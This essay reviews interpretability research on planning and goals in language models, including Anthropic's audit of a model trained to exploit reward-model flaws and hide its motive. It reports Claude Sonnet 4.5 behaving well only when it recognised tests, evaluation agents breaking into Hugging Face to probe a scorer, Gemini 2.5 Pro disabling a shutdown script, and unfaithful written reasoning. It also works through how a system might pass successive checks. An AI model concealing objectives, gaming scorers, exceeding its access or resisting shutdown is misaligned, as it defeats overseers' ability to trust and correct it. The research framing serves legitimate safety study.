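Each small network so far has had only one task, so any goal inside it concerns that task. A language model gets a new task with every prompt, so we also have to ask where a goal comes from. The prompt may state it, as when a user tells the model to reach the square marked G. The model may form a plan for its next line of text, which matters only until the line is written. Or training may have left the model with a lasting goal that it pursues whatever the user asks. Garriga-Alonso's worry about scheming concerns lasting goals, but researchers have mostly tested prompted goals and short plans, which are easier to set up.

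### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* is the closest match to the toy studies. It tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, roughly 15,000 times as many as the Sokoban network. The researchers gave the model each grid as text, with one symbol per square, and told it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. For each move, the model wrote some reasoning and then gave a direction.

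The tests used 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floor to mazes without loops, with ten runs of the model on each. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor, but only 66.6% of its moves were right in the mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model doesn't seem to rely on a fixed habit like the mouse's tendency to run to the top-right corner.

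The model could see the whole grid at all times. When the researchers instead hid squares until the agent came near them, the agent walked into walls and returned to known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model of the time, also returned to dead ends.

In another test, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in every run. The researchers then removed the door but left the now-useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for an agent with no preference.

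The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it couldn't use, but it had learned to do so from its own rewards. Part of the language model's tendency to go for keys may instead come from the prompt, which explained at length how keys open doors, even when the grid had no door.

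### A blurred map and a short plan

The researchers looked for a map inside the model by recording its activations just before and just after it wrote its reasoning. They used tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) that are the same in every prompt, so the model's attention heads must have moved any information about the grid there from other tokens.

The probe received these activations and the coordinates of one square, and predicted what was on that square. A probe with a hidden layer was right for 75.7% of squares on 11-by-11 grids. The resulting map nearly always marked the goal's true square as the goal, but it also marked some neighbouring squares and often missed walls. The probe's most likely square for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the right one, even on the largest grids.

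A linear probe managed only 39.1%, and the researchers conclude that the model stores the map in a non-linear form. That doesn't follow, because a linear probe of this design could hardly have succeeded. Its score for "the agent is at column x, row y" has the form

w·h + a·x + b·y + c

where *h* is the list of activations. The difference between the scores of two squares is

a(x₁ − x₂) + b(y₁ − y₂)

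which doesn't contain *h* at all. The probe therefore ranks the squares in the same order for every grid and can't move the agent around its map. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

The researchers also checked whether the model's moves make sense on the decoded map. On that map, 82.5% of all its moves were optimal, and 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been right. They take this to suggest that many failures occur because the model represents the grid poorly, not because it lacks goal-directedness.

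This is plausible, but the reverse comparison weakens it. Of the moves that look like mistakes on the decoded map, 61.1% to 86.6% were right on the real grid, depending on grid size, probably because the probe had misread the model. A wrong map will also make some bad moves look good by chance, since two of the four directions often lead towards the goal on open floor. To judge the 57.9%, we would need the same figure for maps decoded from unrelated grids.

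Evidence for a plan is weaker. Another probe, itself a small transformer, predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time from the activations before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those after it. It got all of the first five moves right at most 7.3% of the time, using the activations before the reasoning.

Random guessing among four directions would get five moves right 0.1% of the time. Someone who knew that the goal lay above and to the right, and that the model would move only in those two directions, could toss a coin at each step and get all five right (1/2)⁵ = 3.1% of the time. The blurred map alone might therefore explain much of the 7.3%. In Sokoban, by comparison, a linear probe could predict most box moves 50 steps ahead.

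The researchers ran causal tests, and most came out negative. They moved the agent or the goal on 7-by-7 grids, recorded the model's activations, and copied these into a run on the original grid. Copying activations in one layer at a time changed the model's move in none of 456 attempts, even when the attempts targeted the tokens from which the probes had decoded the map.

Copying the activations of all layers at once did change the move. According to the main text, this worked only at the grid's tokens and the token just before the answer, while the appendix says it always worked. Either way, replacing everything the model has computed at the grid's tokens is much like showing it a different grid, so the result shows that the model uses the grid, which was already clear from its behaviour.

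GPT-OSS-20B pursues a goal from its prompt fairly competently, and a probe can recover the goal's approximate location. However, nobody has shown that the model causally represents a plan by Taufeeque and colleagues' definition. The information might be spread over many layers, as the researchers suspect, or the model might use a different copy from the one the probes read.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

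Poetry has given clearer results. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes a rhyming couplet. The model could improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

The researchers trained a second network to re-express part of the model's computation in terms of 30 million "features", each ideally standing for one recognisable idea. They used the features to form hypotheses, then tested these by intervening in the original model.

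One prompt gave a first line about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line with a different structure that ended in "habit". When both words were suppressed and "green" was added, the line could end in "green", although that doesn't rhyme. The edit had no effect at any tested token other than the line break.

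In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. This is the same kind of test as Bush and colleagues' edits to the arrows in Sokoban, because the researchers chose an outcome and the model usually produced it. The planned word also affected the words before it. In the carrot poem, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

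Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tool may miss some plans. They also warn that the cases they present are successes, and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Two candidate words were active at once, much like two rival routes in Sokoban, but nothing shows that the model compared the lines those words would lead to.

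### How common is this planning?

Several groups have since looked for the same thing in open models, whose weights anyone can download and edit. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a plan both to cause the model to produce the planned word, which they call forward planning, and to shape the preceding words to suit it, which they call backward planning. They reject decoding alone as evidence, because a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 doesn't need a plan even though its future outputs are predictable.

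One simple test of planning uses the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" because the next word is "accountant". Among five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

In the larger models, features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Making them five times stronger made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong, and this also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Those models seem to have the beginnings of a planning mechanism, but it is usually too weak to decide the outcome. The plan in this test extends only one word beyond the next word.

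Results were largely negative for couplets, which require a longer plan, but they included evidence of forward planning. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then often switched to the new rhyme, up to about 40% of the time. The largest model normally finds an exact rhyme only about 60% of the time.

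One test for backward planning compared lines that a model wrote with and without steering towards a new rhyme. The last word was removed from both lines, and the model was then steered towards the new rhyme to complete each one. If the model had planned the steered line around that rhyme, the rhyme should have been easier to reach from that line than from the unsteered one, but there was almost no difference. The features suggest that these models write most of the line with little planning, detect that its end is near, and only then look back to the first line for the sound they need.

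Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built each steering vector by subtracting the average activations for lines with one rhyme from those for lines with another, then added it at a single token near the end of the first line. In nearly all the models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model produced the correct rhyme without steering.

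They also tested whether the earlier words in the second line lead up to its rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme word more often than chance. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal and starts at a billion parameters, although it is stronger in larger models and in those further trained to follow instructions.

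The word "universal" should be read with caution, because the edit worked in all models at the last word of the first line but had a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Changing a model's representation of the last word is close to changing the word itself, so that edit would also affect a model that did nothing to prepare the rhyme until the end of the second line.

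The deleted-word test is better evidence, but shared topics could explain part of the result. If the first line is about bedtime, the second probably will be too, so "night" is a likely last word whether or not the model planned it. Steering reduces this problem because the first line keeps its original topic, but a vector made from lines that end in words like "king" may still carry some of their meaning as well as their sound.

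The two studies also use different tests. Maar and colleagues test whether a line suits its rhyme better than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen test whether steering makes the line suit the new rhyme better than the old line did. A weak tendency could pass the first test but fail the second, which is harder. The results agree better on questions that call for "a" or "an". Steering towards a different answer changed the article in all 23 models, before the model reached the noun.

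Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help explain the disagreement about position. They trained linear probes to predict the upcoming rhyme word in models of up to 70 billion parameters from three families. At the line break, the probes worked well in the largest model of each family. The rhyme word comes an average of eight tokens after the line break, but in ordinary text, probes predicted a word that far ahead no better than word frequencies did.

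The researchers then replaced the activations at one token with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although the probes had found the rhyme at the line break. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line. This is the same problem as with channels A and B in the five-by-five grid, but in models with tens of billions of parameters.

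In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the information about the rhyme to the line break. Swapping only what these heads carry from the rhyme word produced the other rhyme in 57% of cases. All of these percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% runs from 48% to 78%. The experiment shows where the model stores the rhyme, but not whether it writes the rest of the line to fit that rhyme.

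| Study | Models | Effect of changing the rhyme before the line begins | Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Works at the line break | Yes, in the published examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Works moderately in the two largest | Hardly |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, 1 to 32 billion | Works at the last word; pronounced at the line break only in two Gemma sizes | More than chance in all |
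| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion | Works at the last word; at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | The patching measures only the rhyme |

At least one commercial model therefore plans the next line of a poem, and the precursors of such planning grow with size in open models. But size can't fully explain the difference, since a model with 27 billion parameters stores a usable rhyme at the line break and one with 70 billion doesn't.

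Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the training method also matters. A model that learns to predict existing text always sees the correct earlier words, so if it fails to plan for "accountant", the training text supplies the "an" anyway. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage planning more strongly. The Sokoban network learned the second way, but nobody has tested this explanation by training otherwise identical language models both ways.

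### A lasting goal that researchers put there

A rhyme plan lasts only until the line is finished. To study a goal that persists across conversations, Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) deliberately built one into a model, as Garriga-Alonso did with his earliest toy models.

Companies often train chatbots with the help of a reward model, a second network that scores answers in imitation of human judges. Researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models. One was that they overrate recipes containing chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. They used made-up documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku about the flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it did so.

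The resulting model also exploited the five flaws it had never practised, and new ones it met only during testing. The flaws have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly favour them. A general objective of scoring well with reward models explains this better than a list of separate habits would. Like the rat that changes its route after learning where the water has moved, the model combined an existing preference with new information.

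Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had learned its behaviour, and three succeeded. They talked to the model, searched its training data, and used sparse autoencoders. Some also wrote the opening of a private "scratchpad" for the model to continue, and the continuation sometimes showed that the model was taking care not to mention reward models. Finding the documents about the flaws was the decisive step for the successful teams. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

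The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one for flaws in reward models. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data using the same sentence worked equally well, because the sentence and the documents are about similar things. The result is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden thought than it first seemed.

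The autoencoder did better in a harder case. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette finds only recipes, but some features active while the model writes the recipe are for flaws in reward models. Switching these features on and off changed whether the recipe included chocolate.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the same model in more detail. In 100 short exchanges laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, their main feature for reward-model flaws was active every time. When they gave the model the same short texts without that layout, it was active once. Suppressing this feature and related ones had the following effects:

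| Unwanted behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | 48% | 12% |
| Urging the user to call the emergency services after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

By contrast, the model had practised adding chocolate in training, and most of the influence towards that behaviour came from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, rather than through the features for reward-model flaws. The model seems to have learned both a general objective and a direct habit that serves it, much as Garriga-Alonso expected networks to store familiar behaviour as ready-made skills. A search for the objective alone would miss part of why the model adds chocolate.

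As with the mouse and its cheese, the suppression experiments leave open whether the intervention removed a goal or a belief. The features represent the idea that reward models have certain flaws, which is a belief. Without it, a model could still aim for high scores but lack the information needed to get them. A devaluation test could help. If researchers told the model that newer reward models penalize rhymes about poems, a model pursuing high scores should drop the rhymes, while one that merely acts out what the documents describe might keep writing them.

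The researchers knew the model's objective, so they could grade each method against it, as they could with an objective planted in a toy model. However, training determined how the network stored this objective. Anthropic points out that a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains its behaviour, so the auditing game may have been easier than a real audit.

The planted goal also isn't long-term, although it lasts from one conversation to the next. The model can satisfy it within a single answer, so it never has to give up a high score now for something better a hundred steps later. The audit shows that researchers can sometimes find a lasting goal that others have deliberately planted in a language model. None of these studies has found a lasting goal that arose in ordinary training, whether long-term or not.

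### Judging motives from behaviour and written reasoning

Identifying a model's motives became a practical problem in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In an August investigation, METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. METR based this conclusion on the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, not on interventions on their activations.

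As with the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, we can't tell from the agents' behaviour alone which goal produced it. They might have investigated the scorer to do well on the task in their prompt, or because they had a lasting tendency to seek high scores, like the model in Anthropic's audit. These two explanations would call for different remedies.

Written reasoning can help tell them apart, if it reflects what the model is computing. Lindsey and colleagues show a case where it doesn't. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of a large number by five, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model can't calculate such a cosine directly. It wrote down 0.8 as though it had, but the features showed that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written steps changed to match.

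Someone who read only the steps would think the calculation had led to the result, when the result had come first. In September 2026, OpenAI reported weaker chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning overseers can learn less about the model's behaviour from its written reasoning.

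## What carries over from small models to frontier language models?

Garriga-Alonso's plan ends with frontier language models, and studying a small network could help researchers understand a large one in three ways. Methods such as steering vectors might work at any size. The small network might also give researchers a hypothesis to test in the large one, such as that it builds a route backwards from the goal. Finally, the large model might contain the same mechanism, so an explanation of the Sokoban network would already describe part of it. So far, methods have carried over most successfully and mechanisms least.

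### Steering vectors, from the maze to Claude

In early 2023, the cheese vector had worked in only a few mazes. Alex Turner, who worked on the maze project, still estimated a 60% chance that similar vector arithmetic could change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% in March, when other vectors failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later after better results.

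Turner and several collaborators then tried the method on GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and reported the results in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). The researcher runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as a word for anger and a word for calm, and records the activations at one layer. The difference between them, multiplied by a chosen strength c, is then added while the model continues some unrelated text:

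h′ = h + c · (h_anger − h_calm)

If the method works, the continuation becomes angrier but still makes sense.

GPT-2-XL's early layers contribute most of what makes the "anger" vector work. The model turns each word into a list of numbers before its first layer. If adding the vector only amounted to inserting the word "anger" into the prompt, adding those raw numbers at layer 20 should work as well as adding the usual vector. But the usual vector had the largest effect, and the raw numbers had much less effect than a vector taken just before layer 2.

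This idea came only partly from the maze network. Earlier work on "truth vectors" in language models had inspired the cheese vector, and other researchers had already used similar subtractions to change the style of sentences.

In another small network, a DRC, Taufeeque and colleagues added a fixed multiple of a probe's weights to the activations, as others had done in language models, and the agent began to move at random. Bush and colleagues had used fixed additions successfully on a DRC of the same design, so even very similar networks can need different methods.

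In 2025, Anthropic's researchers used steering to test a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their alignment tests had found no misbehaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When the researchers subtracted a vector for this awareness, the misbehaviour rate rose to roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The vector came from a single pair of prompts. One told the model, roughly, that it was in a test, and the other that it was talking to a real user (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

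We can't treat the 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested and could also have caused misbehaviour by damaging something else. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not make it blackmail anyone in the blackmail scenario. The model's mentions of tests are therefore an incomplete measure of whether it has recognised one.

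By 2026, steering had become an ordinary research tool. Maar and colleagues used it to change the planned rhyme in 23 open models. Researchers still have to find out for each model where to add a vector, how strongly, and what else it changes.

Researchers have also had similar experiences with sparse autoencoders in small and large models. Taufeeque and colleagues looked through an autoencoder's features and noticed that the DRC represents its next move. They then found the same information in the raw channels. Averaged over the four directions, the F1 score for detecting the next move was 89% for single channels, 90% for linear probes and 83% for autoencoder features. Nanda reports the same pattern in language models, where autoencoders are good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for but do worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knows the concept.

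### Do circuits recur?

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for studying toy language models before his team changed direction. These models have one to four layers but train the same way as large ones. He hoped to find circuits (groups of connected components that do one job) that also appear in larger models. He also hoped to learn which methods and intuitions work, but he was less sure of this because some techniques that do well in toy models seem to do worse in larger ones.

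His main example was a circuit for continuing repeated text. Suppose an article mentions "Marta Kowalska" and "Marta" appears again later. An attention head in an early layer has labelled each word with the word before it, so "Kowalska" has the label "Marta". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, matches the current word to that label and copies "Kowalska" as its prediction.

Nanda and his colleagues found this circuit in two-layer models, and then in every model they examined. It appears suddenly during training. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) adds that the change causes a visible bump in the model's training error curve.

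Olah uses "motif" for a pattern that repeats within one network, and "universality" for patterns that repeat across networks. He compares circuits to cells, which biologists can study in general because cells have much the same parts across species. If each species' cells had entirely different parts, biologists would probably study only humans and a few domestic animals. Similarly, if universality were mostly false, interpretability researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that companies stopped replacing them every year.

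The evidence for universality is strongest for simple features, such as the similar edge and curve detectors found in many vision networks. The evidence for planning is much weaker. Five Sokoban networks of the same design learned path channels, and the tree transformer also extended a route backwards from its goal. But when Ma and Rui looked for the upcoming rhyme in three large language models, only one used the copy of the rhyme at the line break, even though the models have broadly similar architectures and were doing the same task.

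Induction heads are also a favourable case for transfer, because continuing repeated text is useful in almost any document, and toy language models have the same architecture and training objective as the large models that Nanda hoped to explain. The DRC has a different architecture and was not trained on text.

### The same job done differently

Researchers have found functions in language models that resemble those of the Sokoban network, but the mechanisms seem to differ. They have not reported path channels or plan extension kernels in a language model.

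Garriga-Alonso, speaking on AXRP, compared the DRC's thinking steps to a language model's chain of thought, since both give a network more computation before it acts or answers. But the DRC keeps its intermediate results in its activations, whereas a language model also writes some of them as text and reads them back. Writing each word involves a random choice among the likely next words, so a researcher can't trace the whole calculation through the weights as they can within a single step of the DRC.

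The two kinds of network backtrack differently. In the DRC, negative activations travel back along a blocked route. In a language model trained to reason, backtracking often appears in the text, in a sentence that starts with "Wait". Google DeepMind describes a project in which researchers compared such a model with its base model. The two models' predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, including those that start with "Wait". After the word "Wait", the base model was fairly good at backtracking.

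This suggested that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at judging when to. To test the idea, the researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to add a steering vector for backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

Someone who had studied only the DRC might have usefully asked how this model gives up on a bad plan. But they would probably have missed the answer if they had looked for negative values spreading backwards.

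### No board to read from

The DRC's activations share the layout of the Sokoban board, but a language model arranges its activations by position in the text. If the model is planning a software project or a negotiation, no channel contains a map of the steps.

Researchers can find a map inside a model even when the input doesn't contain one. The maze transformers received a shuffled list of connections, and probes still recovered the walls. Text also has some structure that researchers can use, which is how they knew to look for a rhyme at the line break. In both cases, however, they knew what the map or the plan should contain.

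A missing layout also makes it harder to divide the network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes reverse-engineering a network as splitting it into simpler parts, working out what each part does, and then testing that description. The first step was easy for the DRC because most of its channels turned out to be meaningful parts. In a language model, a single component often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity.

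One likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has activations. Suppose a network has only two activations but needs three features. It can give each feature a direction, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

- A: (1, 0)
- B: (−0.5, 0.87)
- C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction and adds up the results. If only A is present, the readings are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C. The network can recover the right answer by replacing the negative values with zero. If A and B are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network still detects both features, but at half strength. The arrangement works well when few features are present at once.

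A researcher who looked only at the first activation would see it rise for A and fall for B or C, and might struggle to name it. Olah thinks superposition also hides larger patterns, because networks benefit from packing largely unrelated features together. He had far more success finding organised families of features in vision models.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the features that superposition packs together, but neither they nor probes were enough to explain even the tiny DRC. Examining individual channels and kernels worked for the DRC, but superposition makes that approach the hardest to use in a language model.

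Researchers don't always need a full explanation of a model to change a known behaviour. They could redirect the DRC's boxes with a probe before anyone had described its kernels, and Anthropic could reduce Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests while understanding very little of how the model works. A partial explanation is less useful for establishing that a model has no hidden goal, because the goal could be in a part that nobody has explained.

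### Abstract goals, and goals from the prompt

Garriga-Alonso chose Sokoban partly because the game strongly favours planning towards one goal. Language models learn from the writing of people with many different aims, and then from human ratings, instructions and a wide range of tasks. They may develop a mixture of habits and preferences that training on Sokoban would not encourage.

Researchers can partly address this by training small networks that have several goals. The mouse in the maze, which is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, is an accidental example. When companies train language models by reinforcement on long tasks with one reward at the end, that part of training is also more like Sokoban than text prediction is. Researchers don't know how much it makes the models' goals more alike.

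Working out what a language model's goals are is a harder problem. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpreting learned search* that Sokoban's actions and goals are concrete, whereas those of a language model probably make sense only at a higher level of abstraction than single tokens. Anyone can check a probe's prediction that a box will leave a square upwards, but to check a probe's prediction that a model wants more influence, someone must first decide whether making a backup, asking for a password and flattering a manager all count as seeking influence.

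Planting a goal, as Anthropic did for its audit, avoids this problem because the researchers have to describe the goal to plant it. A planted goal may also be easier to recognise than one that emerges from ordinary training.

A language model's goal can also come from its prompt, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B on the grids. Some small networks, such as the tree transformer, also take their goal as an input, so they can help researchers study this case. A more useful small model would have both an instructed goal and a lasting preference from training, so that researchers could learn to distinguish the two.

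### If scheming needs no search

Garriga-Alonso's own doubts are about what he set out to detect. He told AXRP that conversations at the workshop where they recorded the interview had made him "way less sure" of his research, though he still thought it made sense.

If scheming is reactive, a scheming system could work like the reflex agent on the five-by-five grid, which has no list of scored routes. A detector that looks for a system choosing the highest-scoring option would then find nothing, and its users might wrongly conclude that the system isn't scheming.

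Sonnet 4.5 shows that a model might need only a simple mechanism to behave well under observation. It recognised a test and behaved well, and subtracting one vector was enough to change the result. Nothing in the published account implies that it compared several possible futures first. Nor does this show that the model was scheming, since it could have learned that tests call for caution without having any hidden aim. For a system that works this way, looking for the signal that triggers the good behaviour would be more useful than looking for a search over possible futures.

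Filan replied that getting around human safeguards after deployment could still take a lot of planning. Garriga-Alonso agreed that it might, if the safeguards were complicated enough and many things had to go right.

A simple calculation supports Filan. Suppose a forbidden action has to pass eight independent checks, and a system acting on habit gets past each one 70% of the time. It will get past all eight only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). A system that anticipates the later checks could do much better, but it might do that planning in its written reasoning, which overseers could try reading first.

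Even when a network does plan, its scores may be hard to identify. Garriga-Alonso had hoped that a detector could reveal when a network expects a large reward. In the DRC, a probe that used the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in the network's estimate of future reward, depending on the layer. However, a probe that used only each channel's average over the board did nearly as well. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that both probes were just counting the squares the agent was going to step on, a number that almost determines the reward in Sokoban. A detector for when a language model expects a large reward could similarly depend on something that happens to correlate with reward in the researchers' examples.

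### The case for going straight to large models

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for complete explanations of networks, but by late 2025 it had moved to problems it could test on current models. In an interview with Wiblin that year, Nanda said the most ambitious version of the field's original vision was probably dead.

The team gives two main reasons. The first is that models have become much more interesting, because researchers can now directly study awareness of tests, cheating and possible deception, which earlier models hardly showed. The second is that progress towards complete explanations has been disappointing. The obstacles the team lists include superposition, long interactions with tools, and self-repair, in which the rest of a network compensates when a researcher removes a component. Self-repair would complicate Garriga-Alonso's idea of setting a planner's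 scores to zero, because another part of the network might replace them.

The team recommends starting with simple methods, and its study of shutdown shows why. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script when it learned, while solving maths problems, that it would be shut down before it had finished. The model's written reasoning suggested confusion over two conflicting instructions rather than a desire to survive. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

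The team leaves toy models, very small language models and deliberately constructed model organisms off its list of good places to begin exploring, because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalise. It also argues that a model far from the systems people worry about is usually most useful for learning which methods work. The record of steering vectors fits this argument well.

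One reader who objected to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* commented that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have achieved less by trying to. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The history of steering partly supports both views. Turner's group found the cheese vector while exploring a maze network out of curiosity, but it tried the idea on a language model within months, and that quick test made the result useful elsewhere.

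Google DeepMind regards reverse-engineering networks as one bet among several and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their success with the DRC raises the hope that researchers could find, audit and correct the goals of language model agents if those agents search internally, which is uncertain.

### Ninety-six channels and thirty million features

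Researchers inspected all 96 of the Sokoban network's output channels by hand and couldn't label 21 of them. Kimi K2, an open language model from Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 775,000 times as many as the Sokoban network.

The number of channels or features to label is a better measure of the work than the number of parameters, because nobody labels parameters one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. If each item took ten minutes, a person would need 16 hours to label the DRC's channels and 5 million hours, or about 2,800 years of full-time work, to label those features. The difference is even larger for connections, since there are about 9,000 ways to pair a sending channel with a receiving one in the DRC and 9 × 10¹⁴ ways to pair the features.

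Researchers can explain what a model does on one prompt instead of all of them, as Lindsey and colleagues did. But Taufeeque and colleagues note that such explanations hold only for that prompt, while an explanation based on the weights applies to every input. This matters for a hidden goal because the behaviour that reveals it may occur only on prompts that nobody has tried.

Features may also come in families. If a model has one feature for each combination of a word and a language, a researcher could understand the pattern without examining every feature, much as one can understand a large database without reading every entry.

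Finally, AI systems could do the labelling. Olah thinks this may be necessary, but worries about relying on one AI system to check whether another is safe. The automatic labelling of the four further Sokoban networks is somewhat encouraging, but a program could check each of those labels against the agent's future moves, and no similar check exists for a label such as "intends to mislead the user".

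### A rung in between

Some existing models already lie between the DRC and a frontier system, but each lacks something that a study of long-term goals would need:

| Model | Works in text | Needs many steps of foresight | Has a known goal that the prompt doesn't state | Cheap to train many times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban DRC | No | Yes | Only the reward is known | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B on grids | Yes | Yes | No | No |
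| Anthropic's audited Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A model with all four properties might be a transformer of a few hundred million parameters, trained first on ordinary text and then with reinforcement learning on long text-based games. In one game, it could run a delivery depot for 200 turns on a fixed supply of fuel. Wasting fuel early would cause trouble much later, as pushing a box into a corner does.

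The discount factor would have to be higher than in Sokoban. At 0.97, a reward 200 turns away keeps 0.2% of its value, so it would barely affect what the model learns. At 0.99 it keeps 13%, and at 0.995 it keeps 37%.

The researchers could train ten copies of the model and give five a lasting preference by rewarding them for any fuel left at the end, without mentioning this in any prompt. A second team, told that there are five such copies but not which, would then try to identify them. The chance of sorting all ten correctly by luck would be 1 in 252. The researchers should also train some of the five to hide the preference whenever the text mentions an inspection, to test whether a method can detect reactive scheming as well as scheming that needs a plan.

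The team should then try its method on games where the scarce resource is money or battery charge, because a probe that had only learned to recognise talk about fuel would fail there. The team should also try to remove the preference while leaving the model able to answer questions about how much fuel remains. This would separate the goal from the belief better than the cheese experiments did.

Google DeepMind would probably accept this kind of project, despite its low opinion of artificial models. Its examples of good tests include giving a model a hidden goal and asking other researchers to find it. DeepMind would also expect a comparison with the simplest methods. If someone could sort the ten copies just by playing a few games with them or reading their written reasoning, success with probes would be less impressive.

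A trillion-parameter model is about a million times larger than the DRC. Researchers could repeat the same test at each tenfold increase in size that they can afford. This would show the size at which a method starts to fail, and whether it fails because the model is larger or because its goals have become harder to define.
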